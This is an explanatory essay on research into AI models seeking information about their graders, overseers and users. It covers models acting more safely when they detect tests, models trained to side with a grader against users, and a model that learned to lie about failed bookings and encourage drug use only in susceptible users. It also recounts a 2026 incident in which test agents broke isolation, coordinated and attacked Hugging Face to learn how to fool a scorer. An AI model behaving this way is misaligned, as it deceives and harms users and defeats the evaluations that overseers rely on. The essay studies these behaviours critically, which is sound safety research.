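Researchers can check whether a model uses what it knows by changing that knowledge and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. In their 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI altered how much the models' reasoning mentioned being tested. The more aware the models were of being tested, the less likely they were to act covertly, for example by withholding relevant information from their users.

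Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model behaved badly somewhat more often. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of tests has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

These models behaved better when they thought they were being tested, so the tests made them look safer than they were. The experiments don't show why. The models might be trying to please whoever is watching, or they might just have learned to associate good behaviour with situations that look like tests.

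The same ambiguity makes it hard to tell whether a model is working for its grader or for its users, because both aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what users want. In a well-known case from simpler systems, a game-playing agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

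In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two aims by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained the model further on invented documents about what the grader rewards, so that what it believed the grader rewarded conflicted with what users or developers wanted. They then measured how often the model did what each party preferred.

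They applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. On coding and alignment tasks, these copies often sided with the grader against users or developers, and tended to do so more as training went on.

This is better evidence than a count of remarks about graders, because the experimenters changed the belief and the behaviour changed with it. It suggests that training on a score can make a model respond to what it believes about its grader. But the experimenters planted the belief, so the study doesn't show that models seek out such information. It also doesn't show that a model would try to change the grader's preferences. Finished products normally go through safety training and may behave differently from these copies.

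### Picking out the people who can be influenced

An earlier experiment gave models both information about people and a way to influence them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from its users. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the replies users had especially liked or disliked, then began another round with the updated model.

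In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback if the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead.

In another setting, users told the model about a harmful urge, such as a temptation to take drugs. Some gave positive feedback if it encouraged them to act on it, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. For one pair of users with almost identical descriptions, a difference in character traits changed its answer. The model still did this when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible.

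This strategy works only if the model can tell which users are susceptible. Suppose a harmful reply earns one point more than a good one from a susceptible user and one point less from anyone else. A model that can't tell users apart would lose an average of 0.96 points per conversation by giving everyone harmful replies, so it scores higher by behaving well. A model that can pick out the 2 per cent who are susceptible would gain an average of 0.02 points per conversation by harming only them. Similarly, when the greenhouse program could see its operator's plan, it messaged her only on nights when she meant to cut the power.

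Williams and colleagues point to the same difference between users and the paid annotators who rate answers for developers. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate a particular answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But it may know a lot about a user from the conversation.

The model learned manipulation from a narrow, short-term score, without needing a long-term plan. The conversations about harmful urges contained only one reply from the model, and its reward came from the feedback on that reply. Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding the model over up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much.

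The harm was also hard to detect and remove. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task it led the trained model to replace lies about the booking with subtler attempts to put the user off the trip.

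The experiment shows that training can produce targeted manipulation, but it does not settle whether the model intended to manipulate people. The model's written reasoning sometimes described a willingness to deceive them. It nearly always justified this as being for the user's own good, and sometimes misread the situation to make the justification fit. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and caution that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

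The experiment's main weakness is that the users were simulated and the experimenters chose which of them would reward harmful replies, so it doesn't show how common such people are. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly, so the behaviour was not limited to one small model. There is also some evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback could lead models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. This harm is milder, and the models misled annotators in general, so the study doesn't confirm that models would single out susceptible people.

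### Do agents gather the information they need?

In these experiments, models used information they already had. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would make an effort to get more, using simulated building blocks. The model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, choosing from three, four or five. It doesn't know their heights but can measure any block as often as it likes. Each measurement is typically off by 10 per cent, or about 1 centimetre for a block 10 centimetres high. Averaging four measurements of that block reduces the typical error to about half a centimetre, and the model knows that repeated measurements give a better estimate.

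A poor tower might mean that the model can't estimate heights well, or that it didn't bother to. To separate the two, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to do nothing but estimate the height of a block. They used its errors there to calculate how good a tower it could build if it applied the same ability to the larger task. Their measure of goal-directedness is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}$$

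where $R_{\pi}$ is the model's actual result, $R_0$ is the result of choosing at random and $R_c$ is the best result its abilities allow. If random towers average 15 centimetres, a model could manage 17 and it builds towers of 16, its score is 0.5.

Most of the eight models fell short of what they could have done, especially in gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. For instance, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and carried on without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. When the experimenters told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved but were still not as good as it could have built.

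A model with an incentive to gather information therefore may not gather it. Everitt and colleagues note that training may also have taught models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would discourage careful measurement. They tested models available in early 2025 and left out those trained to reason at length, because these often made up the results of their own actions. Newer agents can be far more persistent, so the finding may not apply to them.

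### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company to get information. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. An agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, or "flag", as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

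Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they began looking for ways to fool the scorer.

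The most detailed study of the agents' motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They judged that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents hoped that records of earlier ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would contain clues.

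On this account, the agents were intervening for information, since they had no use for Hugging Face's computers beyond what they could learn there. The evidence comes partly from an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the agents' reasoning and list every motive it found:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
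| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI system also judged that about 60 per cent of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, and that about 30 per cent mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other attempts.

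These numbers are less reliable than they look. Wijk and colleagues say they did not have time to check the classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, made the classifications, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The sample also leaves out agents that joined at other times, including those that started the attack. One of the main coordinators wrote that it might find other agents' records of its exact task, which sounds at least as much like a search for a solution. As in the experiment with simulated users, an agent's written reasoning may not be what drove its behaviour.

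According to OpenAI's report, the agents were instead trying to cheat by finding solutions online. It is hard to tell whether they wanted solutions or clues about the scorer, because a record of an earlier attempt could contain both. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the motive was often ambiguous. Both accounts have the agents mainly seeking information, which is fairly well established. It is plausible, but less certain, that they mainly wanted information about the scorer.

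It is also unclear whether the agents had worked out that the information would be worth the effort. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and joined in the hope of finding something interesting. OpenAI's review of the main model's training suggests a possible source of this habit. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it, and was rewarded for the result. This kind of probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the model. An agent that had learned to search wherever it could would behave much like one that had calculated the value of the information.

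The agents were also wrong about OpenAI's scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, it never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out. If they had known this, they would have had no reason to look for clues at Hugging Face.

Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit a local goal. An agent that valued only its own score would have no reason to harm its chances to help others, yet several agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail so that the rest could learn about the scorer. Some of these agents had concluded that they had little chance of passing anyway, so they had less to lose. But many others freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. OpenAI had trained its models to work together using an official tool, and believes they extended this habit to other channels.

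In one case, an agent limited its search for information where a person was involved. It was able to email the owner of a private dataset and considered asking for access. It first put the idea to the other agents, and dropped the plan after one of them objected that this would be manipulating a real person. However, Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely made much difference to what the agents did.

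After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would break into computer systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. The tasks were as hard as before, so outside information would have been just as useful. An incentive to get information is therefore far from sufficient to explain what the agents did in July, though it may be necessary.

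### Information with no means of influence

None of this research examines an AI system that has an incentive to know about something but no way to influence it. The model that learned to pick out susceptible users could change how they responded. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to understand the scorer so that they could fool it. Even in the experiments on test awareness, a model that detects that it is being tested can use this to influence what its overseers conclude.

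The experiment with building blocks comes closest. A model can't change a block's height by measuring it, so measuring is useful only for information. But the blocks are part of the task rather than the outside world, and the experiment has no overseer.

A cleaner experiment could use a simulated greenhouse run by a program that is subject to power cuts. The experimenters would fix the operator's plans for every night in advance, so that the program couldn't change them, and let it read her calendar, though each reading would slightly reduce the plants' growth. If it read the calendar more often than a second program whose power never failed, it would have learned to seek information about her even though it couldn't control her. The experimenters could then let it send messages to a simulated operator who might change her mind. A third program, trained under the same power cuts but without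 the calendar, would be able to send the same messages. If the first program learned to persuade her sooner than the third, even after the experimenters took the calendar away, that would be evidence that learning to predict people makes it easier to learn to control them.
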